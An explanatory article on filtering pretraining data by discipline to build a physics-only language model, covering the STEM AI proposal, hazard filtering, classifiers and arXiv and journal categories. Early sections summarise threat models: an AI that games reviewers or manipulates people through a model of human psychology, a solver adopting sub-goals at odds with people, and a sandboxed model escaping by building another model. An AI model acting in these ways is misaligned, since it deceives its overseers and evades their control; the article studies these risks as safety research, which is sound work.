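# Filtering training data by discipline to build a physics-only AI model

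## What a physics-only model is for and how a training corpus is filtered

A physics-only model is a language model trained from scratch on a corpus, or body of training text, meant to contain physics and nothing from other disciplines. Most large language models train on text scraped from across the web, which includes medicine, politics, cookery and computer security. Some AI safety researchers have wondered about a system that is strong in one technical field and ignorant of nearly everything else, reasoning that a model cannot misuse what it never learned. Physics looks like a natural candidate because it has a huge literature, with its own journals and library sections.

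Choosing training documents by discipline may not be enough to keep a model to physics. A person or program has to decide which of many millions of documents count as physics, and much of physics has no clear boundary with chemistry, biology and materials science. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the restriction.

### The STEM AI proposal

The closest published proposal is "STEM AI", which Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The developer trains a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internals) to check that its reasoning stays within those subjects. The aim is to build a powerful problem-solver that does not model human beings.

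Hubinger expects that a system without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking people. It might also be less likely to develop goals of its own during training, since learning to model an agent, such as a person, may push a model towards acting like one. The system could still be very useful. Hubinger mentions protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses, and suggests that whoever had such a system could use the resulting lead to help make other kinds of AI safe.

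The same paper also describes weaknesses in the approach. Hubinger thinks that the best possible STEM solver, in the limit of training, would probably still adopt sub-goals that put it at odds with people, because some sub-goals help with almost any task. The sandbox could also fail, because a model that considers only STEM problems could build a second model that considers other things. In 2020 Hubinger left open how well machine learning would do on hard science compared with language, and worried that a STEM-only system would have too few uses. Finally, a STEM-only system could not help with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It might speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, with no matching gain in safety. Using it for something like whole-brain emulation (simulating a brain on a computer) might help, though Hubinger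 was unsure.

The alignment objection looks like the most serious of these, because better filtering makes it stronger. The more completely a corpus leaves out information about people, the less the model can contribute to any question about what people want.

A physics-only corpus also differs somewhat from what Hubinger proposed. STEM AI trains on abstract problems, whereas a corpus consists of papers and textbooks that people wrote for other people. The benefits Hubinger lists, protein folding and cures for disease, need biology. Restricting the model to physics gives up much of that benefit, which makes sense only if there is a separate reason to exclude biology.

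### Three aims and their borders

A developer might want a model to be ignorant of people, of dangerous biology, chemistry and weapons, or of AI itself. Each goal requires filtering out different training data, though discussions of restricted models tend to conflate them.

Hubinger refers readers to Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* for the fuller case for keeping a model ignorant of people. They imagine asking an advanced system to design a city's mass transit network, then checking the design before it is built. If the system has no model of people, the design looking good is decent evidence that it is good. If the system does have one, the design may look good because the system has learned what reviewers approve of. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material. They add that manipulation is much easier with a good psychological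 model of the victim, and that a bug could have worse consequences in a system full of information about human preferences than in one that solves puzzles.

For this aim, psychology, history, news and fiction must be removed, while most of chemistry and cell biology could stay. But human authorship shows everywhere. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles carry information about their designers, and they suggest that an AI raised in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to form a model of humans than one trained on human writing. Physics papers are human writing too, in which physicists thank funding agencies, disagree with rival groups and explain why their work matters, so a physics corpus is at best a compromise by Kumar and Garrabrant's standard.

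Keeping a model ignorant of hazards requires a much narrower filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to remove text bearing on biological threats from an otherwise general corpus, and had no reason to remove text about people, physics or most of biology. A physics-only filter suits this aim badly, because it would exclude harmless botany along with pathogens and let in the physics of nuclear weapons. Commercial filtering also tends to target harms. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the language model's corpus and plan further detectors for individual harms, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

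The literature offers less support for keeping a model ignorant of AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a model trained to predict text may end up predicting what other AI systems, possibly malign ones, would write, without its users noticing. It proposes setting up the model's inputs so that it predicts humans instead. This is in tension with the first aim because it treats humans as the safe thing to model. A corpus filter would have to drop both writing about machine learning and writing by machines. Physicists use neural networks in their analyses and chatbots in their drafting, so selecting text labeled as physics would not exclude either kind. A cut-off date would probably exclude more of both.

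O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and fails for broad tendencies, such as toxicity, that a model can show without knowing anything precise. If they are right, hazardous facts are the best of the three targets. Evidence about people would be harder to filter out because it is spread through nearly all writing.

### How a filter works

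Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout the corpus. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter stage that uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model answer questions.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so that model would have a perplexity of 8.

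Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use a model's loss on a subject's texts as a proxy for its knowledge of that subject. They divide what a model might learn into a forget domain, which the filter should prevent it from learning, and a retain domain, which the filter should leave intact. In their work, medicine is the forget domain, and the retain domain includes the closely related field of biology. For a physics-only model, the retain domain is physics and the forget domain is everything else, so the forget domain is unusually large relative to the retain domain.

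Filtering starts with labelling each document by discipline. Some documents already have a label from an author, editor or librarian. For example, a physicist picks a category for a paper on the preprint server arXiv, though arXiv's categories mix physics with neighbouring fields. Most web pages have no such label, so developers use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples and then labels the rest.

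For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Essential AI (2025) had a large language model label about 105 million web pages by subject, trained a much smaller model on a sample of the results, and ran the smaller model over 23.6 billion pages. Each page received a subject code from a public-domain relative of the Dewey Decimal system, in which 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 53 is physics. Some pages also have a secondary code, so a developer selecting physics pages can accept physics as either code, only as the primary code, or only when there is no secondary code.

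Once the documents are labeled, the developer can filter them with an allowlist or a blocklist. An allowlist keeps only documents with approved labels, so it drops any that nobody could classify. A blocklist drops only documents that match listed labels or terms, so it keeps the unclassified ones. A physics-only corpus needs an allowlist, because nobody could list every subject that isn't physics.

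O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers related to biological threats. They flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. One version of the filter removed flagged documents outright, and another passed them to a classifier for further review. This kind of word list would be hard to use for filtering around physics, where "cell" can mean the repeating unit of a crystal or a component of a solar panel.

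The developer also has to choose how much to remove at a time. If a paper on particle detectors contains one paragraph about radiation doses for tumours, a document filter must keep or drop the whole paper, while a token filter can remove the paragraph or just a few words of it. Rathi and Radford describe two ways to filter tokens. In the first, the unwanted tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. This keeps the surrounding text coherent but may still let the model learn something about them. The second replaces the tokens with a blank marker, which keeps them out of the model's input but leaves gaps in the text.

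Classifiers usually give a score instead of a yes or no, and the threshold is the score at which the filter acts. Suppose a pile of 1,000 documents contains 100 on physics, and the filter keeps whatever scores above the threshold:

| Threshold | Documents kept | Physics among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 57 | 57/60 = 95% | 57/100 = 57% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 90 | 90/120 = 75% | 90/100 = 90% |

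Precision is the share of selected documents that belong to the target subject. Recall is the share of the target subject's documents that the filter selects. Lowering the threshold here selects 33 more physics documents and 27 more from other subjects.

Precision also depends on how common the subject is. If the same classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, filters 1,000 documents of which only 10 are physics, it keeps 9 of the 10. If it still misjudges one in thirty of the others, it also keeps 33 non-physics documents, and precision drops to 9 in 42, or about 21%. This example is closer to the real situation because physics is a small part of the web.

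For a physics allowlist, the main safety risk is low precision, which lets documents from other fields into the corpus. Low recall only loses physics text. For a blocklist, the risk is low recall, which leaves hazardous text in, while low precision removes harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter. On one test set, their blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were on target. Their classifier's threshold was 0.0105, so a score just above 1% was enough to flag a document.

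Recall is hard to measure because nobody can read billions of pages to find what a filter missed. Essential AI estimated it by taking websites that people had judged to be at least 90% on the target subject and counting the share of their pages that the filter found. This is sensible, but pages on a dedicated mathematics site are easy to classify. A physics-only filter will go wrong on harder pages, such as a paper on the mechanics of cell membranes, and a test like this reveals little about those errors.

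### Shelves and barriers

Many machine labels are derived from library codes, so they use librarians' definition of a discipline, which serves a different purpose from filtering. According to OCLC's *Introduction to the Dewey Decimal Classification*, cataloguers place a work in the discipline it is meant for, even if its content comes from another, so that books used together are shelved together. A zoologist's general book on agricultural pests, for example, goes under agriculture. Removing everything classed as zoology would therefore leave that book, and the zoology in it, in the corpus.

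Physics has the same problem. A book on both the science and the engineering of electrodynamics goes under physics (537.6) if the engineering mainly illustrates the science, and under engineering (621.31) if the theory is only a preliminary. Either book could teach a reader both subjects. When a book treats two subjects equally and no special instruction applies, the cataloguer uses whichever number comes first, so a book split evenly between a physics topic and a chemistry topic can end up in physics because 530 comes before 540. That rule works for a library, which has to shelve the book somewhere, but a filter that relies on it will admit the chemistry half of the book along with the physics.

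Developers then regroup the codes into their own categories. In *Data Darwinism Part I*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Essential AI's classifier to sort a large collection of scientific books and papers into nine disciplines, with physics and chemistry separate. The mapping table in *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) assigns codes 530 to 539 to physics and 540 to 549 to chemistry, but it gives astronomy its own label and puts 621, applied physics, under engineering. A developer who kept only the texts labeled physics would lose the astronomy and much of the electronics.

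Filtering by label can also miss material filed under another subject. Essential AI checked FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and found that only 61.9% of its documents had any mathematics code. Physics, economics and applied physics were common among the rest. Qin and colleagues excluded science from their training corpus but kept 493 billion tokens from other mathematics collections. If those collections resemble FineMath, the corpus still contained some physics.

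## arXiv's categories as a physics filter

arXiv is the obvious place to start building a physics allowlist. Researchers post papers there without waiting for a journal, and every paper has a subject label. Sigurdsson (2020), writing for arXiv, counted 1,777,731 papers in 158 categories, with about 15,000 more arriving each month. A developer can download the labels for free and have a list of physics papers the same day. Whether everything on that list is physics depends on how papers get their labels and on what arXiv counts as physics.

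### How arXiv files a paper

arXiv has eight groups: physics, mathematics, computer science, quantitative biology, quantitative finance, statistics, electrical engineering and economics. A group contains archives, and most archives contain categories. Physics is the only group with more than one archive. It has thirteen, including astro-ph (astrophysics), cond-mat (condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids) and hep-th (the theory of particle physics). Confusingly, one of the thirteen is also called physics. It holds subjects with no archive of their own, such as optics, fluid dynamics, chemical physics and biological physics.

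Every paper has one primary category and may be cross-listed in others. Sigurdsson describes how a paper gets these labels. The author picks a primary category when submitting. A program scans the text and may recommend a different one, which the author can accept, add as a cross-list or ignore. A volunteer moderator for the category, usually a senior researcher in the field, then looks at the paper. Moderators can see the program's scores, and a paper that scores highly for a category its author didn't choose may also go to that category's moderators. arXiv has the final say over the primary category and the cross-lists. Authors can appeal, and *Appealing a moderation decision* asks them to explain how the paper's content fits the category they want.

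Moderators change the categories of only a few percent of submissions, according to Sigurdsson, and often they just add a cross-list. In *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv explains that a moderator who sees no problem does nothing, and the paper is posted. Most labels are therefore chosen by the author and only lightly checked by moderators.

In *Crosslisting articles*, arXiv tells authors to cross-list a paper if it is of direct interest to another category's readers. It adds that more than one or two cross-lists are rarely appropriate, and that it removes bad ones. A filter can therefore treat a cross-list to a biology category as a good sign that a paper contains some biology. A missing cross-list is much weaker evidence that the paper contains none, because the author may have used the customary one or two on other categories, or never thought of biologists as readers.

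### How the scheme grew

Physicists had preprint categories long before arXiv. Roth (2026), a historian and sociologist, traces them to the library at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its librarians began collecting preprints in the late 1950s because visiting physicists were missing the papers that colleagues mailed to their home institutions. They assigned the papers simple subjects, such as "detectors" or "accelerators", only to order the list, and the subjects followed the interests of CERN's own researchers. According to the library's staff manual, "the rejection of 'border' material is inevitably somewhat arbitrary."

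arXiv started in August 1991 as a service for particle physicists and has added subjects as other communities joined. The split that matters most for a physics filter is the one that produced quantitative biology. By the early 2000s, physicists were posting work on proteins, gene expression and evolution in five categories: Soft Condensed Matter, Statistical Mechanics, Disordered Systems and Neural Networks, Biological Physics, and Adaptation and Self-Organizing Systems. Some wanted a single place for it.

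*Mapping Subsets of Scholarly Information* describes how Ginsparg, Houle and colleagues checked whether arXiv received enough biology papers to justify a separate archive. Volunteers went through 5,565 papers that five arXiv categories had received between January 2002 and March 2003, and judged that 466 of them, or 8.4%, were mainly about biology. Ginsparg and colleagues corrected a few of these labels, trained a classifier on them and ran it on all 28,830 papers in the same subject areas since 1992. The classifier identified 1,649 as biology, and their yearly share had grown from roughly 1% to nearly 10%. arXiv opened the new archive, q-bio, in mid-September 2003 and asked researchers whose papers had been flagged to send future work there.

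The 8.4% figure is a rough contamination rate for a filter. If a developer had treated those five categories as physics in 2003, about one in every twelve papers collected would have been biology. The amount of biological text was probably higher, because the volunteers counted only papers with biology as their main subject. The figure is also more than twenty years old, and some of this work has presumably moved to q-bio since then. Dropping q-bio, however, would remove many papers by physicists. *Is there any measurable benefit in publishing preprints (2014)* reports that biologists were slow to use arXiv and that the section's main users came from physics.

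Categories that arXiv added later also changed what the existing ones cover, so a developer using thirty-odd years of papers needs to keep track of dates. According to *About the Physics Archive*, arXiv launched quantitative finance in December 2008 for papers that people had been submitting to condensed matter or to Physics and Society. Condensed matter papers from before then may therefore include some about markets. In April 2017 arXiv added Applied Physics, where one of the first papers was about burning jet fuel. Physics Today (2017) called the addition a rare change for a famously consistent site.

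Roth, citing earlier research on arXiv, describes General Physics as a category for papers with no specific audience, and says arXiv can move papers there from the category the author chose. The label reflects a judgement about who would want to read a paper, so it is weak evidence of the paper's subject.

### What the official descriptions cover

arXiv's official guide, *Category Taxonomy*, describes most categories in a few lines. (Quantum Physics, a large archive, still has only "Description coming soon".) Several of the physics descriptions go well beyond what most people would call physics.

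arXiv's description of its Biological Physics category includes virology, bioinformatics, microorganisms, evolution and game theory, as well as the mechanics of molecules and membranes. Biomolecules, a category in q-bio, covers DNA, RNA, proteins and lipids, including molecular folding, interactions and single-molecule manipulation. A study that pulls on a single protein to see how it unfolds would fit either category, and would be closer to ordinary physics than a virology paper filed under Biological Physics. A filter that accepts Biological Physics and rejects Biomolecules therefore separates two readerships whose subjects overlap heavily.

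Chemistry is harder to spot because arXiv has no chemistry group. Chemical Physics covers reactions, chemical thermodynamics, solid state chemistry and the chemistry of surfaces. Materials Science is a condensed matter category, and its description includes synthesis. A paper on solid state chemistry can therefore have only physics labels. Medicine has no group either, and much of the medicine on arXiv can go under Medical Physics, which covers radiation therapy and imaging.

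Some physics categories are about people. Physics and Society covers the "collective behavior of societies and groups (human or otherwise)" and the analysis of social networks. Physics Education includes research on students' misconceptions, which can explain how people come to believe false things. History and Philosophy of Physics includes appreciations of individual physicists.

Other categories include AI topics. The description of Disordered Systems and Neural Networks lists neural networks alongside glasses and irregular magnets, which physicists study with similar mathematics. Adaptation and Self-Organizing Systems, in the nonlinear sciences archive, lists machine learning. Plasma Physics mostly covers plasmas, but also includes semiconductor etching, medical applications and fusion reactor design.

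### Three allowlists

A developer could define physics using one of three lists of arXiv categories. The narrowest contains particle physics, gravitation, nuclear physics and astrophysics. The middle list adds condensed matter, and the widest includes the whole physics group.

| Allowlist | Non-physics it admits | Physics it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Astrobiology; astronomical software and databases | Condensed matter, quantum physics, optics, fluids, plasmas, atomic physics |
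| Middle | Also materials synthesis, some protein science, neural networks, perhaps early finance papers | Quantum physics, optics, fluids, plasmas, atomic physics |
| Full | Also virology, chemistry, medicine, social networks, education research, machine learning | Physics filed under mathematics, computer science, engineering or q-bio |

For building a model with no knowledge of people, the narrow list does well because none of its categories is about human behaviour, though physicists still wrote every paper. The middle list is nearly as good. The full list is a poor choice because it includes categories about societies, students and the lives of scientists.

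The narrow list keeps virology and nearly all chemistry out of a model meant to be ignorant of hazards, but it includes nuclear physics. The description of Nuclear Theory excludes reactor physics and reactor construction, so some of the engineering should be absent, but the theory of nuclear reactions remains. The middle list adds methods for making materials and some work on proteins. The full list explicitly includes virology, one of the first subjects the designer of a biosecurity filter would want to remove.

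The narrow list is also the best of the three for keeping knowledge of AI out of a model. Its category descriptions don't mention neural networks or machine learning, although one astrophysics category covers software and data analysis methods, where both are likely to appear. The middle list adds a category with neural networks in its name, and the full list adds another that includes machine learning.

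The narrow list therefore meets all three aims better. However, a model trained on it would learn about quarks, black holes and galaxies but little about semiconductors, superconductors, lasers or fusion. It would also miss most work on nanotechnology, one of the uses Hubinger hoped for in the STEM AI proposal, because that work is mostly in condensed matter and applied physics. A developer might do better to start from the full list and remove individual categories, such as Biological Physics, Medical Physics, Physics and Society, Physics Education and the two that cover neural networks and machine learning. That would keep most of the useful physics, though it would still let in unwanted papers filed under the remaining categories.

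The opening sentence of arXiv's *About the Physics Archive* omits nonlinear sciences from what physics includes, although the list below it has them, so a developer who copies the sentence loses an archive. arXiv's mix of subfields also differs from that of physics as a whole. *Taking census of physics (2019)* compared it with the mix in a large reconstructed collection of physics papers, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical proportions. arXiv scored 0.74, against 0.86 for the commercial index Web of Science, and had disproportionately many papers on particle physics and astrophysics. The narrow list therefore excludes a smaller share of arXiv than it would of physics as a whole.

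### One paper under three rules

A filter based on arXiv categories also needs a rule for papers with labels from both inside and outside its list. In March 2021 Chakraborty, Mugnai and Thirumalai posted "On the emergence of orientational order in folded proteins with implications for allostery". The title combines orientational order, a physicist's term familiar from the way molecules line up in liquid crystals, with allostery, a biologist's term for the way that binding at one site on a protein changes what happens at another. In arXiv's monthly listing, *Soft Condensed Matter (2021)*, the paper's primary category is Soft Condensed Matter, and it is cross-listed under Biomolecules.

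Suppose a developer uses the full list. A rule based only on the primary category would keep this paper, because soft matter is physics. A rule that accepts any paper with at least one physics label would also keep it. A stricter rule that rejects any paper with a non-physics label would drop it, because it is cross-listed to q-bio.

The strict rule still admits papers on biological subjects if all their labels are in the physics group. In *Biological Physics (2025)*, the listing for 2 June 2025, a study of preserved reptile scales and convergent evolution is labelled only Biological Physics. A study of proton tunnelling in DNA, in *Biological Physics (2021)*, has three labels, all in the physics group.

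| Paper | Labels, primary first | Primary category only | Any physics label | No non-physics label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientational order in folded proteins | Soft Condensed Matter; Biomolecules | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Pressure waves in nerve signals | Biological Physics; Neurons and Cognition | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Reptile scales and convergent evolution | Biological Physics | Keep | Keep | Keep |
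| Proton tunnelling in DNA | Biological Physics; Chemical Physics; Quantum Physics | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The strict rule drops a paper that applies a physicist's idea to proteins but keeps one about the evolution of reptiles. It penalises authors who cross-listed their work to reach biologists.

With the middle list, the reptile paper and the DNA paper fail every rule, because the list does not include Biological Physics, Chemical Physics or Quantum Physics. The folded-protein paper still passes the two looser rules, since its primary category is in condensed matter. So the middle list with a strict rule removes all four papers, but it still lets through chemistry labeled only as condensed matter. The same March 2021 listing includes a paper on gel networks by Gimperlein and Schmiedeberg that came out in the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, but its only category is Soft Condensed Matter.

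Mathematical Physics has a second code, math.MP, in the mathematics group. If a program applying the strict rule counts math.MP as a non-physics label, it could throw out the entire Mathematical Physics archive.

The choice of rule matters more when more papers are cross-listed, and arXiv's daily listings give a rough idea of how many are. On 10 March 2025, *Biological Physics (2025)* had eight entries, six of them cross-lists, with three from Soft Condensed Matter and one each from Chemical Physics, Applied Physics and Machine Learning. On 22 November 2024, *Soft Condensed Matter (2024)* had nine entries, three of them cross-lists from Materials Science, Fluid Dynamics, and Disordered Systems and Neural Networks.

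These samples are so small that six out of eight is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 97%. They also show only cross-lists into a category, so they miss a Biological Physics paper cross-listed to q-bio. Still, eight of the nine cross-lists came from elsewhere in the physics group, so they would make no difference to a filter that accepts the whole group. The looser rules disagree only on the machine-learning paper, which "any physics label" would admit and "primary category only" would exclude. Anyone planning a corpus could calculate the full rates from arXiv's public records.

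Older evidence also shows overlap between subjects within physics. *Contents of Physics Related E-Print Archives* counted clusters of related terms that linked pairs of subjects in papers from 1994 to 2002. It found 44 linking Biological Physics with Chemical Physics, 23 linking Soft Condensed Matter with Chemical Physics, and 22 linking Soft Condensed Matter with Biological Physics. These counts measure shared vocabulary, not cross-listing rates. The largest count, 108, was between Classical Physics and General Physics, but a physics filter would keep both subjects.

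### How well a program can assign the labels

A developer who wants to check authors' labels, or extend arXiv's categories to documents from elsewhere, needs a classifier. Ginsparg and colleagues trained one on two thirds of roughly 180,000 titles and abstracts from 78 subject areas, and tested it on the rest. It learned a weight for each word and scored a document by adding up the weights of its words. It recognised categories with more than 10,000 papers very well, but was much weaker on those with fewer than 500.

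Small categories are hard for classifiers partly because of arithmetic. If 1,000 papers out of 100,000 belong to a category, a program that never selects the category is right 99% of the time but has a recall of zero. Ginsparg and colleagues found that their classifier had this bias and missed too many papers in categories of under 1,000. Converting its raw scores into probabilities helped. Seventeen years later, Sigurdsson reported that arXiv's classifiers still struggled with smaller categories, even after adjustments for size. Biological Physics isn't a large category, since *Biological Physics (2026)* lists 25 entries over five listing days in March 2026, including cross-lists, while Sigurdsson's 2020 figure for the average category was about five new primary submissions a day.

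When Ginsparg and colleagues separated biology from physics, they found errors caused by biological terms used in other senses. "Genetic algorithms" are usually a programming technique, and physicists wrote about "epidemics" of rumours, the "evolution" of sandpiles, and "extinction" and "survival probabilities" unrelated to living things. Adding common two-word phrases to the vocabulary helped with some of these errors.

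The weights also show how the classifier handled overlap between fields. "Protein" (+8.57) and "DNA" (+7.08) counted for biology, while "polymer" (−1.33) and "polyelectrolyte" (−1.53) counted against it, even though DNA is a polyelectrolyte, a polymer with electric charges along it. If these words were equally rare, one mention of "protein" would outweigh six of "polymer", so a paper on the physics of protein chains would probably go to biology whatever its approach.

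A modern language model processes whole sentences and should classify papers on sandpiles with little trouble. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on twelve tasks. One task was to pick a paper's primary arXiv category from 172 options, given only its title, using a collection of about two million papers from 2007 to 2022. Across the twelve tasks, a model's recent scores predicted its next year's performance better than older scores did. A developer who tests a classifier on papers from 2010 should therefore test it again on new ones.

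Exact accuracy on this kind of task is also a poor guide to filtering, because it treats confusing two kinds of particle physics as the same mistake as confusing physics with biology. Only the second mistake would affect a physics allowlist.

A better classifier won't fix the definition of physics either. A classifier trained on arXiv's labels learns that virology can count as physics, because arXiv's description of Biological Physics includes it. It could match authors' category choices perfectly and still let through the papers the developer wanted to exclude. A developer who wants a different definition has to relabel some papers, as the q-bio volunteers did.

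### The case for using the categories anyway

Still, arXiv's labels are better than most of what a developer could find elsewhere, and they are free and easy to use. *Grounded autonomous research (2026)*, a project in computational physics, assembled 11,083 papers from six arXiv categories covering just six months. Its choice of four condensed matter categories, Computational Physics and Chemical Physics also shows where working physicists draw the border of their field.

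The people who assign arXiv's labels usually know the subject and have a reason to choose correctly, since an author who picks the wrong category misses the readers who would cite the paper. Ginsparg and colleagues note that active researchers scan new submissions in their field every day, and Sigurdsson's ideal moderator is someone who would be checking the category each morning anyway. Web pages have no comparable group of readers who might notice a wrong label.

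Some category boundaries are also sharp. The descriptions of the experimental particle physics and nuclear physics archives exclude detectors and methods of analysis, which have their own categories. General relativity and string theory overlap with few fields outside physics and mathematics. Even in the five categories where arXiv expected to find the most biology, the volunteers in 2003 judged that more than 91% of papers were not mainly about biology.

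A developer could therefore reasonably rely on the narrow list as it stands and check papers individually in soft matter, chemical physics and biological physics, where the labels are least informative. This checking would be feasible because these categories are a small part of arXiv. But arXiv's labels cover only papers posted there, so a developer who wants the rest of the physics literature needs another source of labels.

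## Journals, citations and machine-assigned fields as a physics filter

Most physics papers have no arXiv category, because they predate arXiv or their authors never posted them there. Nearly all of them appeared in a journal, though, so a developer could list the physics journals and keep only the papers published in them. How well that works depends on how much physics appears in other journals and how much non-physics appears in the listed ones.

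### Physics outside the physics journals

Sinatra, Deville and colleagues (2015), in *A century of physics*, tried to find all the physics papers in Web of Science, a commercial index of journal papers and their citations. They took their definition from the Cambridge physicist Sam Edwards, who said, "Physics is what physicists do". They looked for papers that physicists cite and that cite physicists.

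One study began with a core of about 2.4 million papers, published in 242 physics journals between 1900 and 2012. For every other paper with some link to the core, it compared the share of references and citations that led there with the share expected if links ran between papers at random. The core is about 9% of the 27 million papers in the index, so a paper with 40 links would, very roughly, have three or four to the core by chance, and a paper with 20 links to the core would stand out. The study added the papers that stood out and repeated the procedure until it found no more.

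Among papers outside the core, about 4.5 million cited physics papers more often than chance predicts, and 3.8 million were cited by physics papers more often than chance predicts. Sinatra and colleagues counted an outside paper as physics only if it met both conditions, which 3.2 million did. This brings the wider physics literature to 5.6 million papers. An allowlist of the 242 journals would catch 2.4 million of them, or about 43%.

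The filter would miss some famous papers. The founding paper of chaos theory appeared in the *Journal of the Atmospheric Sciences*, and six papers reporting work that won physics Nobel prizes are among the 3.2 million. Hopfield's 1982 paper on neural networks is also among them, though a developer who wanted a model ignorant of AI would want that paper excluded.

It's less clear that all 3.2 million papers are physics in the sense a filter needs. Together with the core, they make up around 22% of all scientific papers since the 1980s, which seems too large a share to be physics. Sinatra and colleagues describe the added papers as indistinguishable from core physics in subject matter as well as citations, but their algorithm didn't use the text. A paper that is plainly chemistry would pass both tests if it borrowed methods from physicists and physicists then used its results. The 43% is therefore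 the recall of a journal list under a very broad definition of physics. Under a narrower definition, the list's recall would be higher, and the 3.2 million papers would be most useful as a list of borderline cases to check.

### What the error rates imply for a corpus

Sinatra and colleagues tested the algorithm on papers classified as physics by two general journals, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It found 1,088 of the 1,178 papers, or 92.4%. It also wrongly included 17 of 3,715 papers known to be unrelated to physics.

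An error rate of 17 in 3,715 sounds negligible, but it applies to a very large pile:

- Papers outside the wider physics literature: 27 million − 5.6 million = 21.4 million
- Rate of wrong inclusion: 17 / 3,715 ≈ 0.46%
- Expected wrong inclusions: 21.4 million × 0.46% ≈ 98,000

That is about 3% of the 3.2 million added papers. The estimate is based on only 17 errors, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.27% to 0.73%, which gives between 57,000 and 157,000 papers. The article's main text puts the index at 40 million papers instead of 27 million, which would raise the middle estimate to about 157,000. If the algorithm misses physics papers at the same rate overall as it did in the test, it also left out about 250,000 of them.

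The real number of unwanted papers is probably higher, because the test looks easy. Papers in *Science* and PNAS tend to collect many citations, which gave the algorithm plenty of links to use, whereas a paper in a small journal may have too few to show a pattern. The 3,715 papers were also chosen for having nothing to do with physics. A virology paper is much easier to reject than a chemist's paper on thin films, which is the kind a physics filter will have trouble with. If the index held two million borderline chemistry papers and the algorithm admitted a fifth of them, that alone would add 400,000 unwanted papers, four times the estimate above.

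The data also stop in 2012. Rerunning the method on newer papers would only partly help, because a paper needs citations from physicists before it can qualify, so the method can't classify anything published last month. Several of the same researchers extended it to 2015 for their 2019 census of physics. Starting from 294 journals, they found 3.2 million core papers and about 4.5 million others, so the journals' share was almost unchanged at 42%.

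Thurner, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The role of mainstreamness and interdisciplinarity for the relevance of scientific papers*, linked two papers if both cited the same earlier works, which can be done on the day a paper comes out. Papers in the *Physical Review* journals, the main family of American physics journals, formed clusters that matched scientific fields, with some papers lying between clusters. The share of these interdisciplinary papers stayed constant over recent decades, so the problem of assigning papers to a field doesn't seem to be growing, at least in these journals.

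### Journals that straddle fields

A journal allowlist also needs someone to decide which journals are physics, and simple rules give odd results. A rule that accepts physics publishers would keep *PRX Life*, which publishes research on living systems, because it belongs to the American Physical Society. The same rule would drop *Soft Matter*, which covers gels, foams, polymers and membranes, because it belongs to the Royal Society of Chemistry. A rule that looks for "physics" or "physical" in the title would drop both journals. Both rules would keep the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, with all its chemistry, because it has a physics publisher and "Physics" in its title.

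*Physical Review E* is harder to judge than the other *Physical Review* journals because of how the original journal was divided. According to Smith (2020), in *Physics Subject Headings (PhySH)*, the editors introduced a numbered subject index in 1964 and used its categories to split the journal in 1970. *Physical Review B* got solid state physics, *C* nuclear physics, and *D* particles and fields, while *A* took atomic physics, fluids and general topics. *E* split off from *A* in the 1990s to take some of the general, interdisciplinary and fluid topics. A developer could accept *C* and *D* whole, but would need to go through *E* paper by paper.

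Even an unambiguous physics journal publishes papers that also belong to other fields. Sinatra, in *Physics, Interdisciplinarity, and the Chaperone Effect*, gives the example of Dan Shechtman, a materials scientist who published a discovery in *Physical Review Letters* in 1984 and won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. A journal rule files the paper under physics, which accounts for 52% of its influence in Sinatra's breakdown, compared with 27% for engineering and only 10% for chemistry.

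### Sharp and blurred borders

Sinatra and colleagues also divided physics into ten subfields and measured how often papers in each cite others in the same subfield. Papers in nuclear physics, plasma physics and astrophysics do so about 23 times more than chance predicts. The figure is only about four times for the largest subfields, which are general physics, interdisciplinary physics and the two halves of condensed matter. This suggests that a filter could isolate nuclear physics cleanly but would separate condensed matter poorly.

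Some of that contrast is an effect of size. If every subfield made half its references to itself, a subfield with 5% of the papers would cite itself 10 times as often as chance predicts, and one with 20% would cite itself only 2.5 times as often. Sinatra and colleagues found that this ratio of actual to expected self-citation is inversely proportional to a subfield's number of papers, which is roughly what we would expect if every subfield made the same share of its references to itself.

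The figures for citations between subfields are better evidence. Nuclear physics receives up to seven times fewer citations than expected from the four largest subfields. Its small size alone wouldn't cause that, so there is probably a real gap between nuclear physics and research on materials. But these figures compare parts of physics with one another and don't directly measure the border with chemistry or biology. The algorithm could also assign only 1.9 million of the 5.6 million papers to a subfield.

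The 2019 census covered 135,877 physicists who had published at least five papers between 1985 and 2015. Of these, 63% worked in two or more of nine subfields. Condensed matter had the highest share of specialists, 42%, followed by particle physics with 34% and nuclear physics with 25%. Fewer than 1% of the physicists in interdisciplinary physics worked only there, and most had moved in from condensed matter or general physics.

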